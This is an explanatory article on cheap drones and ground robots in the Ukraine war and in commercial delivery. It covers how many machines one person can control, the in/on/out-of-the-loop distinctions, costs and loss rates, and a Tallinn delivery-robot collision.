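# Low-cost small and medium robots in war and business, and the problem of human control

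## What a low-cost robot is and how a person controls one

Low-cost robots are uncrewed machines, mostly aircraft and land vehicles, that armies, police forces and companies buy for a fraction of the price of crewed equipment. An uncrewed aircraft is called a drone. An uncrewed land vehicle is called a ground robot or, in military writing, a UGV ("unmanned ground vehicle"). Neither is new. The US military began using the word "drone" in the mid-1930s. But Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 turned them from specialist into everyday equipment. Some Ukrainian brigades now send ground robots forward every night with food, fuel and ammunition.

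Most low-cost robots need a person to control them. Soldiers still drive most ground robots from a distance, according to *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026), a commentary from the American research institute RAND. Each machine therefore needs a constant control link, which is the radio, satellite, mobile-network or cable connection between operator and robot. This dependence on a person and a link causes much of the difficulty of using such robots by the thousand.

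### Small, medium and everything above

The US military sorts drones into five groups by takeoff weight, altitude and speed. C-UAS Hub's *What Do the UAS Groups Mean* explains that Group 1 covers drones of up to about 20 pounds (9 kg), such as the DJI Mavic 3, a consumer camera drone, and Group 2 covers those from 21 to 55 pounds (25 kg). Group 3 goes up to 1,320 pounds (600 kg), with a ceiling of 18,000 feet. The 55-pound line comes from civil aviation, where it is the upper limit for a "small" drone. The Pentagon's policy on defending against drones, however, counts everything up to the top of Group 3 as small, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on drone categories points out this discrepancy. Critics have long complained that Group 3 is too broad, and in July 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a review of it in the Department of Defense memo *Unleashing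 U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (2025).

The top of Group 3 is still a reasonable place to end "small and medium". The Pentagon drew a line there when it put Groups 1 to 3 under a single manager (Department of War, *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems*). Large armed drones such as the MQ-9 Reaper are above that line. They belong to the "high" end of American buying, which *Pentagon Pursues 'High-Low' Approach to Drone Procurement* (Klare, 2025) describes as fewer, more capable and much more expensive machines.

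Ground robots have no agreed size classes. UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine's Ground Drones Are Ushering in a New Era* starts the "large" class at 1.5 tons, which includes the 1.6-ton Estonian THeMIS. Santos's *Milrem Robotics reveals armed UGV to be supplied to Ukraine* calls the same vehicle "medium". Payload is a better guide to what a ground robot is for. The Ukrainian TERMIT, a low tracked carrier, weighs 280 kg and carries 300 kg at about 10 km/h. Odessa Journal reported that its maker's price starts at $12,000. The newer Vepr weighs about 350 kg, carries the same weight and can travel nearly 40 km on a charge. Even the largest aerial drones in Ukraine lift only a few dozen kilograms of explosives, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *The Ukrainian military is set to receive 15,000 combat robots this year* (2025). A working limit for small and medium ground robots is therefore a weight of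 about 1.5 tons and a payload in the hundreds of kilograms, which excludes robotic combat vehicles the size of crewed armour.

The definition also excludes missiles, though the boundary is less clear. A one-way attack drone carries a built-in warhead and flies into its target "much like a missile", according to the Congressional Research Service. Some of these drones let an operator delay the attack, look over several possible targets and choose one, and a few can return if they aren't used. When the operator programs the target before launch and has no control afterward, the drone differs from a missile mainly in its price and what it is called.

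### Cheap, expendable, autonomous, numerous

Officials tend to combine these four words in announcements. The Pentagon described the first purchases under its Replicator program as "all-domain attritable autonomous" systems, using one of several military words for expendable, "attritable". But a robot can have one of these properties and lack others.

The Droid TW 12.7, a Ukrainian ground robot with a heavy machine gun, costs between $10,000 and $30,000. Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026) recounts how a single one held a road intersection against repeated Russian assaults for 45 days in the summer of 2025. A remote operator controlled it with the help of drones overhead.

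A robot is expendable if its user expects to lose many and can afford to, but what users can afford varies enormously. The US Army calls its Launched Effects drones "attritable or optionally recoverable", yet its 2025 budget request covered just 40 of them, at roughly $501,000 each. The Air Force has used "attritable" for aircraft costing $2 million to $20 million. An attritable drone need not be autonomous. Even cheap drones have not always been treated as expendable. Breaking Defense reported in 2024 that some soldiers hesitated even to switch on their small drones, because losing one to a dead battery or a tree would bring an investigation into lost property. Hegseth's memo made Group 1 and 2 drones expendable without changing the drones themselves, by reclassifying them as "consumable commodities, not durable property".

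The Sea Hunter, a submarine-hunting sea drone, is autonomous but not cheap, numerous or expendable. It is a prototype ship that can cross open ocean without a crew for months, and *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment* (Klare, 2023) lists it among the systems the US Navy was testing.

Large numbers are harder to separate from low price. Ukraine contracted 25,000 ground robots for the first half of 2026, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's new frontline robot hauls cargo, evacuates soldiers, and clears mines* (2026). People steer most such machines, and units reuse them when they can. One TERMIT made 18 trips in a month and spent 88.5 hours on the move, according to a soldier's account in the Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive*. So a fleet can be numerous without being autonomous or disposable, but it can hardly be numerous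 without being fairly cheap, since few buyers could afford 25,000 expensive robots. A low price lets a buyer acquire many robots but doesn't reduce the number of people needed to drive them.

### A supply run and a strike

Every robot mission repeats a short cycle of sensing the surroundings, determining what the machine does next, and acting. Under remote control, or teleoperation, a person steers one machine continuously over a communications link. Under supervisory control, a person sets tasks and steps in when needed, while software handles the moment-to-moment steering. An autonomous machine, once given a task, completes it without further human input.

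A reporter for the German broadcaster DW watched a supply run begin at midnight on the Kupiansk front, in Ukraine's Kharkiv region. Enemy drones circled 5 km away as soldiers hurriedly loaded provisions, fuel and combat gear onto several ground robots. The first to leave, nicknamed "Dream", was due to arrive within two hours. Up to this point, people had made every decision, including what the robots would carry, where they would go and when.

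The robot's cameras show the road ahead, and a reconnaissance drone escorting it shows the same ground from above. The pilot, 40 km away, watches the video, decides when to turn or stop, and sends commands that the motors carry out. A second operator flies the drone from another command post, about 20 km away. Software makes no important decisions on a trip like this, and moving one load occupies two people for the whole trip.

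Under supervisory control, the pilot would mark points on a map for the middle of the journey, software would use the camera images to steer from one point to the next, and the pilot would intervene when the robot got stuck. Under full autonomy, the software would also choose the route and find a way round a fresh crater without human supervision. Both are difficult on broken ground under fire. According to RAND, navigating a battlefield takes a great deal of computing power. An onboard computer makes the robot more expensive and complex, while a computer elsewhere makes the robot depend on its communications link again. Ground robots' existing autonomous functions are mostly narrower, such as highlighting enemy positions.

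A strike starts in much the same way. When a reporter for Washington Monthly (2026) visited a strike unit of Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade one night, drone operators were studying daytime satellite images and plotting a route. Three ground robots packed with explosives, each about the size of a medium-sized dog, were to drive overland for five or six hours and blow up a Russian bunker. A satellite did the first sensing, and people chose the target and the route hours before any robot came near the bunker. If the robots are under remote control, operators then drive them, recognise the bunker in the camera picture and send the command to detonate, so the decision stays with a person until the last second.

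Software can take over that last stretch. Final-approach guidance, which manufacturers sell mainly for drones, steers the machine to a target that its operator has selected, even if the link drops on the way. Sellers usually call this "last mile" autonomy, but *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two designs with that name. In one, the drone can finish its mission autonomously if the link fails. In the other, software makes the final selection of the target, within limits that people set beforehand. A buyer therefore can't tell from the term alone whether a person or the software makes that selection.

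### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on weapons describe such arrangements by the person's place in the cycle, or "loop". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on autonomous weapons matches the three common phrases to the categories of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons:

- A human is *in the loop* when the weapon can engage only those targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.
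- A human is *on the loop* when the weapon can select targets itself but an operator can monitor it and halt the attack.
- A human is *out of the loop* when the weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets with no further intervention.

The operators of the bunker strike are in the loop, because people picked the bunker. By this definition they stay in the loop even if the robot loses its link a hundred metres from the bunker and software drives it the rest of the way. "Fire and forget" missiles, which home in on a target a person has identified, fall into the same category. If the robots instead searched a treeline and attacked whatever their software recognised as a bunker, the operators would be on the loop as long as they could both watch the robots and stop them. They would be out of the loop as soon as they lost either ability.

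The directive does not apply to unarmed machines, so for the supply run "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" can refer only to the driving. The pilot is in the loop when steering Dream, on the loop when watching software steer, and out of the loop if the link fails and the robot drives on. The strike robot's operators remain in the loop after losing the link, because in their case the label depends on who chose the target. People who argue about whether a robot is "autonomous" often mean different things, some referring to the steering and others to the choice of target.

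One robot can pass through all three positions in a night. A pilot might steer it out of a village by hand, watch while software follows a route across open fields, lose contact in a patch of jamming while the robot keeps going, and take the controls back near the end. Control over the choice of target can also shift. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical commander who sends a swarm, a group of drones that coordinate with each other, against a particular formation of tanks that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks scatter before the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt for them one at a time, it is unclear whether the commander has still selected the targets, because the directive doesn't specify how tightly an operator must define a "specific target group".

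A drone's hardware does not show how much control a person has over it. The Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril, can carry out a whole attack by itself. Anduril has marketed it with an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still approve or abort each engagement, which would put the human in the loop. STM, which makes the Turkish Kargu-2, says that a human operator carries out the drone's precision strikes in full. A 2021 United Nations report described its use in Libya without a data connection to any operator. Some analysts concluded that it had been fully autonomous there, but STM disputes this.

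Pentagon Directive 3000.09, as revised in 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and permits autonomous weapons that pass a senior review. But a Pentagon official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* had observed shortly before the revision that the phrase "in the loop" never appeared in Pentagon policy.

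### The control problem

Whatever the form of control is called, a person needs spare attention, a working link to the robot, and enough time and information to make a judgment. All three are harder to secure when there are large numbers of cheap robots.

In Ukrinform's *Evacuation Under Fire*, a Ukrainian battalion commander says that evacuating one wounded soldier by ground robot can take 15 to 20 hours, and that the same operator prepares and drives the machine. Some operators work for nearly two days with two or three hours of rest. An army that works this way needs the attention of at least one trained person for every robot on the move. To use fewer people per robot, it must raise its fan-out, the number of robots one person can run effectively at once.

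The link between a robot and its operator can be unreliable. CEPA's *Mechanical Medics Transform Ukraine's Frontline* describes how a Ukrainian navigator named Eugene guided a robot carrying a casualty across 1.7 km of exposed ground. The trip took two and a half hours because the Starlink satellite connection dropped about every five metres. Eugene estimated that 95 out of 100 such missions would fail. A fibre-optic cable is immune to jamming, but it limits the robot's range, and a blast or rough ground can cut it.

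An operator may have too little time or information to judge an attack. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Meaningful Human Command* that a person can have control without steering by hand, but must have adequate awareness of the situation, room to decide and the capacity to intervene. The crew that planned the bunker strike worked from daytime images for an attack that would come before dawn at the earliest. If the link failed on the final approach, no one could check who was in the bunker by then. People disagree about whether approval under such conditions amounts to "meaningful human control", which requires that people have enough understanding, time and power to intervene for the use of force to be their decision. Software that takes over the driving or the final approach reduces the attention the operator needs to give and makes a broken link less of a problem. It also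 moves the human decision earlier, when the person knows less about what the robot will find.

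## Numbers, prices, uses and losses of low-cost robots in war

Ukrainian ground robots completed 203,019 supply and evacuation missions between January and November 2026, according to defence ministry figures in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Robotic Army Is Growing Fast*. The monthly total rose from 7,511 in January to more than 25,000 in August and 31,769 in November. In November 2025 ground robots completed about 2,900 missions, according to *Robots in arms*, a survey by the Russian investigative outlet The Insider. The number of military units using them also grew, from 67 in November 2025 (The Insider) to 117 in January 2026 and 230 in May (Bidochko 2026, *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*).

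To get credit for a mission, a unit records it in DELTA, the army's battlefield-management system, and specialists from Brave1, Ukraine's defence innovation cluster, check the record. Verified missions earn "ePoints", which the unit can exchange for equipment. The government announced points for supply runs only in September 2025, so some of the later growth in these figures may come from units recording trips that they previously would not have reported. The figures also count only completed missions, so they exclude robots that set off but never arrived.

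Ukraine ordered over 22,000 ground robots between January and July 2026, according to a Defense One report cited in UNITED24 Media's *US Military Invests $115 Million in Ground Robots*. This fell short of the defence ministry's plan, announced in April, to contract 25,000 in the first half of the year, twice the number for all of 2025. Most of the robots cost about as much as a used car. The Insider estimates that $340,000 would buy about 35 and send them on a mission, or a little under $10,000 each.

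### What ground robots do

Ground robots mostly carry things. Bidochko reports that in the 3rd Assault Brigade, which has its own ground-robot battalion, roughly 95 percent of tasks are supply or evacuation and 2 percent are combat. An officer at Ukraine's Army Command gave The Insider a different split for ground robots in general: 47 percent supply and evacuation, about 25 percent engineering, and the rest combat and "special objectives". A brigade that moves nearly all its supplies by robot will have a higher share of supply runs than the army as a whole, and the two may also classify tasks differently. Ground robots also lay mines, and the head of Tencore, which makes the TERMIT, says one TERMIT laid more than 1,500 anti-tank mines before Russian FPV drones (flown by live video from an onboard camera) destroyed it.

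Ground robots are used mostly for supply because drones have made the last few kilometres to the front so dangerous. Trucks unload well to the rear, pickups and motorcycles take smaller loads forward, and soldiers used to carry them the rest of the way on foot. The 3rd Assault Brigade's robots delivered 30 tons in January 2025 and 300 tons a month a year later. The brigade also says it now uses robots for all evacuations of its wounded and dead soldiers from the battlefield.

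Robots fight much less often. In the best-known case, a Droid TW 12.7 held a road intersection for 45 days, but accounts differ on how it did so. According to the Atlantic Council's *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026*, the robot was alone at the position and its crew serviced and reloaded it every 48 hours. The Insider, citing the unit's commander, reports that operators sent the robot out each morning and brought it back each evening, which would mean it guarded the intersection only by day. Both accounts come from the unit that operated the robot, and they agree that it kept soldiers out of the position for about six weeks.

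In November 2025, Ukrainian forces rescued a wounded soldier who had been stuck near Russian positions for 33 days, after losing six robots trying to reach him. The seventh, a model called MAUL that a medical battalion had built with an armoured capsule for the casualty, hit an anti-personnel mine and came under drone attack. It drove 37 of the journey's 64 km on a damaged wheel and brought him back alive. If the lost robots cost about $10,000 each, the losses came to about $60,000.

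In July 2026 a sea drone landed a ground robot on the Kinburn Spit, a Russian-held strip of land on the Black Sea. The robot, which had a machine gun and AI-assisted targeting, drove inland and engaged targets. Ukrainian special forces had raided the same spit in person in August 2024. The soldiers of the 123rd Brigade who ran the 2026 operation think it was probably the first of its kind. Bidochko's account doesn't report any damage done by the robot.

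The largest robot assault on record, which became public in early November 2026, failed. Ukraine's Third Army Corps sent 28 ground robots, and no infantry, against Russian positions near the town of Lyman. According to the Ukrainian report *Первый в истории штурм с использованием исключительно роботов* ("The first assault in history using only robots", 24 Канал, 2026), eighteen carried pairs of AT4 anti-tank launchers, two carried automatic grenade launchers to suppress the defenders, and eight were filled with explosives to detonate in the trenches.

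Russian sources say that massed FPV drones and air-dropped munitions stopped the robots. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, agrees that the Russian drones won. This is plausible because ground robots typically move at no more than 15 km/h and show up clearly on thermal cameras, and FPV drones destroy many of them even on supply runs. Axe argues that the defeat won't matter much, because Ukraine is producing tens of thousands of ground robots and a later attack of the same size could succeed. Losing all 28 robots would have cost $280,000 to $840,000 at the Droid's price of $10,000 to $30,000 each.

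But the Atlantic Council piece points out that Ukraine still needs soldiers to clear and hold ground, especially in towns. In February 2026, a Ukrainian regiment used armed and explosive-carrying robots against ten Russian soldiers in Kupiansk, clearing their positions so that other Ukrainian units could occupy them. Robots may have contributed more to the Third Army Corps' offensive around Lyman in September and October 2026, which took more than 176 square kilometres. The commander of the corps' strike-robot unit said they handled up to 80 percent of supply and 90 percent of evacuations there.

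### Drones by the million

Aerial drones are far more numerous, and official figures for them differ because they measure different things. Ukraine's industry has the capacity to make more than 8 million FPV drones a year, according to the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine’s Defense Industry in 2025* (2026). Planned output for 2026 was 7 million military drones of all kinds, a deputy defence minister said in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026*, up from at least 4 million in 2025 and 2.2 million in 2024. President Zelensky has since put production at 10 million a year, TechRadar reports.

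Estimates of how many are FPV drones also vary. The Australian Army Research Centre gives 4.5 million FPV drones for 2025. The Polish research institute OSW (2025) expected about that many drones of all types, of which just over 2 million would be FPV drones, so the Australian figure may well count every type. The upward trend is clearer. *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) reports the ministry's statement in October 2026 that its procurement agency had contracted 5.5 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025 and received almost 3.7 times as many. These figures cover one agency's purchases, not national production as the headline says, and the increase in drones received is almost 270 percent, not 370 percent.

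These drones now cause most Russian casualties. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine’s drones have inflicted over 300,000 russian casualties* (2026) counts 302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by drones between January and 25 October 2026, with 26,000 to 34,000 each month. The ministry says it has video of every hit, but the number comes from one side in the war, and a short video may not show whether a soldier was wounded.

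Ukraine also uses cheap drones against other drones. Russia's main long-range type is the Shahed, a one-way attack drone that Iran designed and Russia now builds itself. A Ukrainian Sting interceptor, a small drone that chases and destroys Shaheds in the air, costs about $2,500, while a Patriot missile that does the same job costs more than $3 million, according to Just Security. Patriot missiles are also scarce. Ukraine fired about 700 in four winter months, more than the roughly 600 of the most advanced type that Lockheed Martin made in a year.

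Ukraine produced 100,000 interceptor drones in 2025, according to the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine. By early January 2026 it was making 1,500 a day, UNITED24 Media reported. The army received twice as many in the first months of 2026 as in all of 2025, the defence minister said in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine doubled all of 2025’s interceptor drones in just four months* (2026). The trade site DroneXL (2026) estimates that it takes two or three interceptors to stop each incoming drone. Two or three Sting interceptors cost $5,000 to $7,500, at most about 1/400 of the cost of a Patriot missile.

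That advantage may shrink. Ukraine's prime minister warned that Russia could launch 6,500 jet-powered Shahed-type drones in November 2026 (Myronyshena, 2026, *Russia could launch 6,500 jet-powered Shahed-type drones at Ukraine in November*). These are faster and harder to intercept than propeller-driven ones. The 2026 war with Iran, where the Shahed originated, has drawn attention to the same mismatch between cheap attack drones and expensive defences.

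### Russia, China and the United States

Russia builds so many long-range drones that Ukraine struggles to match them with interceptors. In January 2026 Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said Russia was making 404 Shahed-type drones a day and planned to reach 1,000, according to DroneXL. According to Katola's *Russia replaces its missiles as fast as it fires them* (2026), Ukrainian military intelligence later put Russia's drone order for the year at more than 100,000 and called it a systematic bet on exhausting Ukraine's air defence. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine’s Defence Forces have neutralized over 400,000 russian drones* (2026) lists 408,000 Russian drones hit by late October 2026. More than 35,000 were Shahed types, and most of the others were smaller fixed-wing drones.

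Russia is behind in ground robots. Researchers have documented 32 Russian models and the combat use of at least 20 of them. The most common is the tracked Kuryer, whose chassis costs about $13,800, judging by The Insider's figures. China's role in this part of the war is mainly as a supplier. Most of the ground robots Russia tested in 2023 were converted Chinese machines, and Russian manufacturers still get foreign components mainly from China. In February 2026, Russian units lost access to Starlink's satellite service, and with it much of their ability to control robots at long range.

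Ukraine's own counts of Russian ground-robot losses conflict. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *More than 3,000 russian UGVs struck by drones* (2026) gives monthly totals that fall from 460 in January 2026 to 215 in March and then rise to 511 in August. By late November, the count for 2026 had passed 4,000. Yet *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (Vivdych, 2026) points out that the Ukrainian General Staff's total since 2022 was only 3,213. A count for one year of the war can't exceed the total for all of it, so the two figures must measure different things. The ministry counts robots that drone units "struck", so a robot hit twice, or repaired and hit again, could be counted more than once.

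Independent counts are much lower. The websites Oryx and Válka.online, which count only losses shown in a published photo or video, had recorded 71 Russian ground robots by 1 April 2026. The ministry's figures for January to March alone add up to 968. Many losses surely go unrecorded on camera, but the gap is so wide that the ministry's numbers are better evidence of a trend than of a total. The trend is also ambiguous, since the rise after March could mean that Russia was using more robots or that Ukrainian drone crews were targeting them more.

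The United States is buying far fewer ground robots, at much higher prices. The Pentagon committed more than $115 million to ground-robot projects in fiscal 2026. The military is spending nearly $25 million on "more than a dozen" IBEX vehicles, made by the American company Overland AI, for the Marine Corps and an Army Ranger regiment. That is up to about $2 million per vehicle, although the contracts may cover more than the vehicles. The $25 million would buy about 2,000 TERMITs at the starting price.

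The Americans are paying partly for autonomy. Overland AI's chief executive argues that robots, like soldiers, should be able to complete missions when cut off from communications. Such robots need less driving, which helps with the shortage of operators, but their price makes them hard to treat as expendable. The gap is similar in drones. The United States makes about 100,000 combat drones a year, according to a Bloomberg figure that Euromaidan Press cites. Hegseth's 2025 "drone dominance" memo was meant to speed up buying, and the Pentagon now plans an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its drone efforts together. Bidochko doubts that ordinary procurement, designed to buy 40 machines over ten years, can buy 4,000 that will be out of date by spring.

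### Can an army afford to lose them?

The case for expendable robots assumes that losing a robot costs less than losing a soldier, that replacements arrive in time, and that there are enough operators.

The Insider reports that supply robots near Pokrovsk survived an average of two trips. A TERMIT there carried about 200 kg and had a starting price of $12,000, so each trip cost $6,000 in lost robots. By the Lowy Institute's figure, a soldier on foot carries about 20 kg, so one robot load replaces ten trips by soldiers, at a cost of $600 for each soldier's trip replaced. Ukraine pays about $340,000 in compensation for each soldier killed. Counting only money, the robot is cheaper if a soldier's risk of dying on a trip is higher than about 1 in 570 ($600 divided by $340,000).

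The result depends heavily on the loss rate. Some robots last much longer, and one TERMIT made 18 trips in a month. But a Ukrainian officer said that in some conditions robots fail to arrive four times out of five. If every failure destroyed the robot, four robots would be lost for each successful delivery.

| Loss rate | Robot cost per 200 kg load | Cost per soldier's trip replaced | Robot is cheaper if the soldier's risk of death is above |
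|---|---|---|---|
| Lost after 18 trips | $667 | $67 | 1 in 5,100 |
| Lost after 2 trips | $6,000 | $600 | 1 in 570 |
| 4 lost for each delivery | $48,000 | $4,800 | 1 in 71 |

Even in the last row, the robot may be the better choice, since a route where four in five robots fail is probably deadly for people on foot too. The calculations leave out repairs, lost cargo and operators' time, which would make robots look worse. They also leave out wounded soldiers, the cost of training replacements and the value of a life beyond what the state pays for it, which would make robots look better. In 2024, the Ukrainian General Staff used a model to forecast that systematic use of ground robots could cut personnel losses in the units they support by up to 30 percent, but the measured effect could be quite different.

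Russia's payment for a dead soldier would buy 15 to 17 Kuryer chassis, but Russian commanders still fear losing robots. The Insider concludes that they find it easier to risk a soldier's life than a valuable piece of equipment. The state makes the death payment, but a commander may have to explain a lost robot. A robot at the IBEX's price would cost as much as about six Ukrainian death payments, so saving money could not justify losing one in a soldier's place.

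Whether replacements arrive in time depends on where the robots are lost. According to the monthly figures in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*, Ukrainian ground robots completed about 86,000 missions between January and July 2026. If every robot had lasted only two missions, as near Pokrovsk, the army would have needed about 43,000 robots. It ordered about 22,000 in that period and about 12,500 in all of 2025, so the Pokrovsk loss rate can't have been typical of the front.

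Some brigades lose robots far faster than an even share of the supply could replace them. Tencore's chief executive said in late 2025 that one brigade was losing two to five a day, or 60 to 150 a month. Ukraine's orders in 2026 come to about 3,100 robots a month, or about 14 for each of the 230 units using them. A brigade in heavy fighting can therefore lose as many robots in a month as four to eleven units would receive.

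Money often limits supply. Ukrainian manufacturers of interceptor drones say they could make more than the government has contracted for, according to DroneXL. OSW estimated in 2025 that a brigade used several hundred FPV drones a month but needed about 2,500, though deliveries have since grown a great deal. An army fighting far from home would find supply harder than Ukraine does, because it would have to bring its spare parts and repair teams.

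The assumption about operators is the weakest. Bidochko writes that each additional drone generally requires another operator, and the head of Ark Robotics estimates that no more than 1 percent of the systems used in combat are truly autonomous. Replacing a $12,000 robot doesn't recover the hours that someone spent driving it. The TERMIT that made 18 trips took about five hours per trip. If the missions of November 2026 took as long on average, operators spent around 156,000 hours at the controls that month. Russia's plans also suggest that large fleets need many people. According to Ukrainian intelligence, Russia's drone forces had about 101,000 personnel in April 2026 and were due to grow to 165,500 by the end of the year.

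### Does it become easier to use force?

If robots take the attacker's losses, commanders and governments may choose force more readily, even though people on the other side can still be killed. Some of the Ukrainian operations fit this worry. The Third Army Corps could send 28 robots to attack a defended line and, if the attack failed, still have all its infantry. With soldiers, its commanders would have had to accept that many might die, and they might not have ordered the attack. Russia's long-range drones let it attack Ukrainian cities night after night without risking pilots.

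Some evidence suggests that low-cost robots may not make attacks or wars more likely. Ukrainian special forces raided the Kinburn Spit in person two years before the robot landed there, so the lack of a robot had not prevented the earlier attack. Bidochko argues that Ukraine's ground robots mainly take over labour and do little to make its forces more lethal. Robots that carry water to trenches or evacuate the wounded are unlikely to tempt a state to start a war. Casualties have not restrained Russia much either. It has kept attacking through a year in which, by Ukraine's count, drones alone killed or wounded about 30,000 Russian soldiers a month.

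In Ukraine, officers have attempted with robots what they would hesitate to attempt with people, including rescues. The conflict cannot show whether a government would start a war because it expected to lose only machines, since Ukraine did not choose the war and Russia invaded before either side had ground robots in any number. A country whose voters punish the government for military deaths would be a better test. Bidochko expects that armies anxious to avoid casualties may want to risk machines in place of soldiers, as Ukraine has done.

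## Low-cost robots in business and policing

Companies and police forces are also using more low-cost robots, and they too must decide how many one person can supervise. The best-documented civilian machines are pavement delivery robots, small wheeled boxes that carry meals and groceries over short distances. In Seoul, one person supervises more than 20 of them. The supply run on the Kupiansk front needed two people for one robot, so the Seoul operation runs more than 40 times as many robots per person. Much of that difference arises because a delivery robot can stop and wait for help when its software can't handle a situation.

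### Delivery robots and their supervisors

Starship Technologies, which began in Estonia, has more than 2,700 robots at over 270 locations in eight countries, according to Sacra's *Bolt pilots robot grocery delivery*. This fleet is small by military standards, since Ukraine has been ordering about 3,100 ground robots a month. Starship's robots make trips of up to 2 miles (3.2 km) in under half an hour, estonia.ee reports, and have completed more than 9 million deliveries.

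The company says it is close to a cost of less than £1 per delivery, Stenlund (2026) reports in *Robot med sex hjul levererar pizza billigare än människor* ("Six-wheeled robot delivers pizza more cheaply than humans"). It can reach that cost only if each supervisor covers many robots. If a supervisor costs £15 an hour and each robot makes two deliveries an hour, supervision costs £7.50 per delivery with one robot per supervisor and about 38p with 20.

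Serve Robotics, an American operator, runs more than 2,000 robots. In December 2026 it announced navigation software that replaces hand-written rules with a single model using cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Rojas (2026), in *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone*, reports that the early rollout cut supervisors' interventions by a third and raised speeds in crowded places by more than 50 percent. If each intervention takes as long as before, the one-third cut would let each supervisor cover 50 percent more robots.

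The Seoul figures, from Baemin delivery operator Woowa Brothers, fit this arithmetic well. At the start, one operator could supervise only two or three robots. After two years of commercial service, interventions per delivery had fallen to about one-eighth of the original rate. An eightfold increase would be 16 to 24 robots per operator, and the company now reports more than 20. The gain seems to have come mostly from robots needing help less often, without operators necessarily getting faster at helping them.

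Woowa Brothers also reports that its robots cover 99.2 percent of their distance without human intervention. The remaining 0.8 percent is 8 metres in every kilometre, about the width of one street. According to Rojas's headline, remote staff steer the robot through "every crosswalk", which can't be right for a robot that crosses several streets per kilometre. But measuring by distance also understates how much work people do, because it leaves out the time an operator spends watching a stationary robot, such as one that waits three minutes at a kerb for the operator's decision.

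Where robots work affects how much help they need. *Delivery Robots Abandon College Campuses Like A Failed Military Occupation* (King, 2026) reports that Starship is moving 1,200 robots from more than 60 university campuses to cities. Campuses have footpaths and slow traffic, while cities have more crossings, construction sites and sudden obstacles, where robots most often need human intervention. A supervisor may therefore be able to oversee fewer robots in a city than on a campus, even with the same hardware and software.

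### A robot stuck at a crossing

Suppose a van is parked across the dropped kerb where a delivery robot needs to cross. The robot's sensors detect an obstacle, and its software searches for a way round. It finds none that it rates as safe, so it stops the robot on the pavement. The robot, which already reports its status to a remote operations centre, now requests help. An operator there, who is monitoring 20 or more robots, selects this one and views the street through its cameras.

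SAE International, the engineering body whose vocabulary most of the self-driving industry uses, distinguishes between advising a robot's software and steering the robot. In *remote assistance*, the operator supplies information or advice while the software drives, for example by confirming that the van isn't about to move and approving a route to the next dropped kerb. In *remote driving*, the operator steers and brakes in real time, which is what remote control means for Ukrainian ground robots. The operator of a stuck delivery robot may do either, and Rojas compares remote driving to driving a video-game character.

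Steering a robot remotely and answering its questions make different demands on the person and the control link. Someone who steers needs an uninterrupted picture with little delay and can't attend to any other robot. Answering a question requires a good view of the scene, but if the answer arrives five seconds late, the robot just waits. Companies can call a robot autonomous in both cases. Starship claims "Level 4" autonomy, a grade on SAE's scale for vehicles that do all the driving within set conditions and can bring themselves to a safe stop. A Level 4 robot may still request advice, but it isn't driving itself while a person is steering it.

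The number of robots one person can cover depends on how long each intervention takes. *Attention and Communication* (Nickerson and Skiena, 2005) cites an earlier study of remote driving in which the average intervention took 161 seconds. The paper warns against generalising from one study, and today's cameras and interfaces are better, so the figure is only a rough guide. If each of 20 robots needed one such intervention an hour, the operator would be busy for about 54 minutes of every hour, and requests would often arrive while the operator was handling another. The robots in Seoul must either request help less than once an hour or get it much faster.

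At a crossing with traffic lights, the robot would probably miss at least one green light in 161 seconds. Pedestrians sometimes help before the operator does. Researchers who studied online videos of delivery robots found seven people pushing a stuck robot, and one of them then escorted it with their arms around it. This help saves the company an intervention and probably never appears in its statistics.

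### Collisions, blockages and injuries

The software of the robot at the blocked kerb found no acceptable path. It is more dangerous when the software finds a path and is wrong. At about 6 p.m. on 26 October 2026, a Starship robot in Tallinn entered a crossing against a red light. A bus driver braked hard, the bus hit the robot, and standing passengers fell. The municipal transport company said up to nine people were injured, according to Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026).

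Wilkins (2026) reports in *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries* that Starship's head of operations blamed bright advertising boards and traffic lights for confusing the robot's sensors. The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing* adds that the company pointed to how the pedestrian and vehicle signals lined up. If the company is right, the robot misread the signal, so nothing would have prompted it to request help. An operator could have prevented the crash only by watching that robot at that moment. An operator who divides an hour evenly among 20 robots can watch each for three minutes.

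Accounts of what happened next conflict. *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn* (Loštšin, 2026) reports that the robot left before the police arrived, and the transport company suggested that leaving might be an offence. Starship says its telemetry shows that the robot went to a safe spot beside the road and stayed there for several minutes. Starship's published explanation doesn't settle whether a remote operator or the software moved the robot, which matters for judging the supervision. Starship rerouted its robots away from the junction while it investigated.

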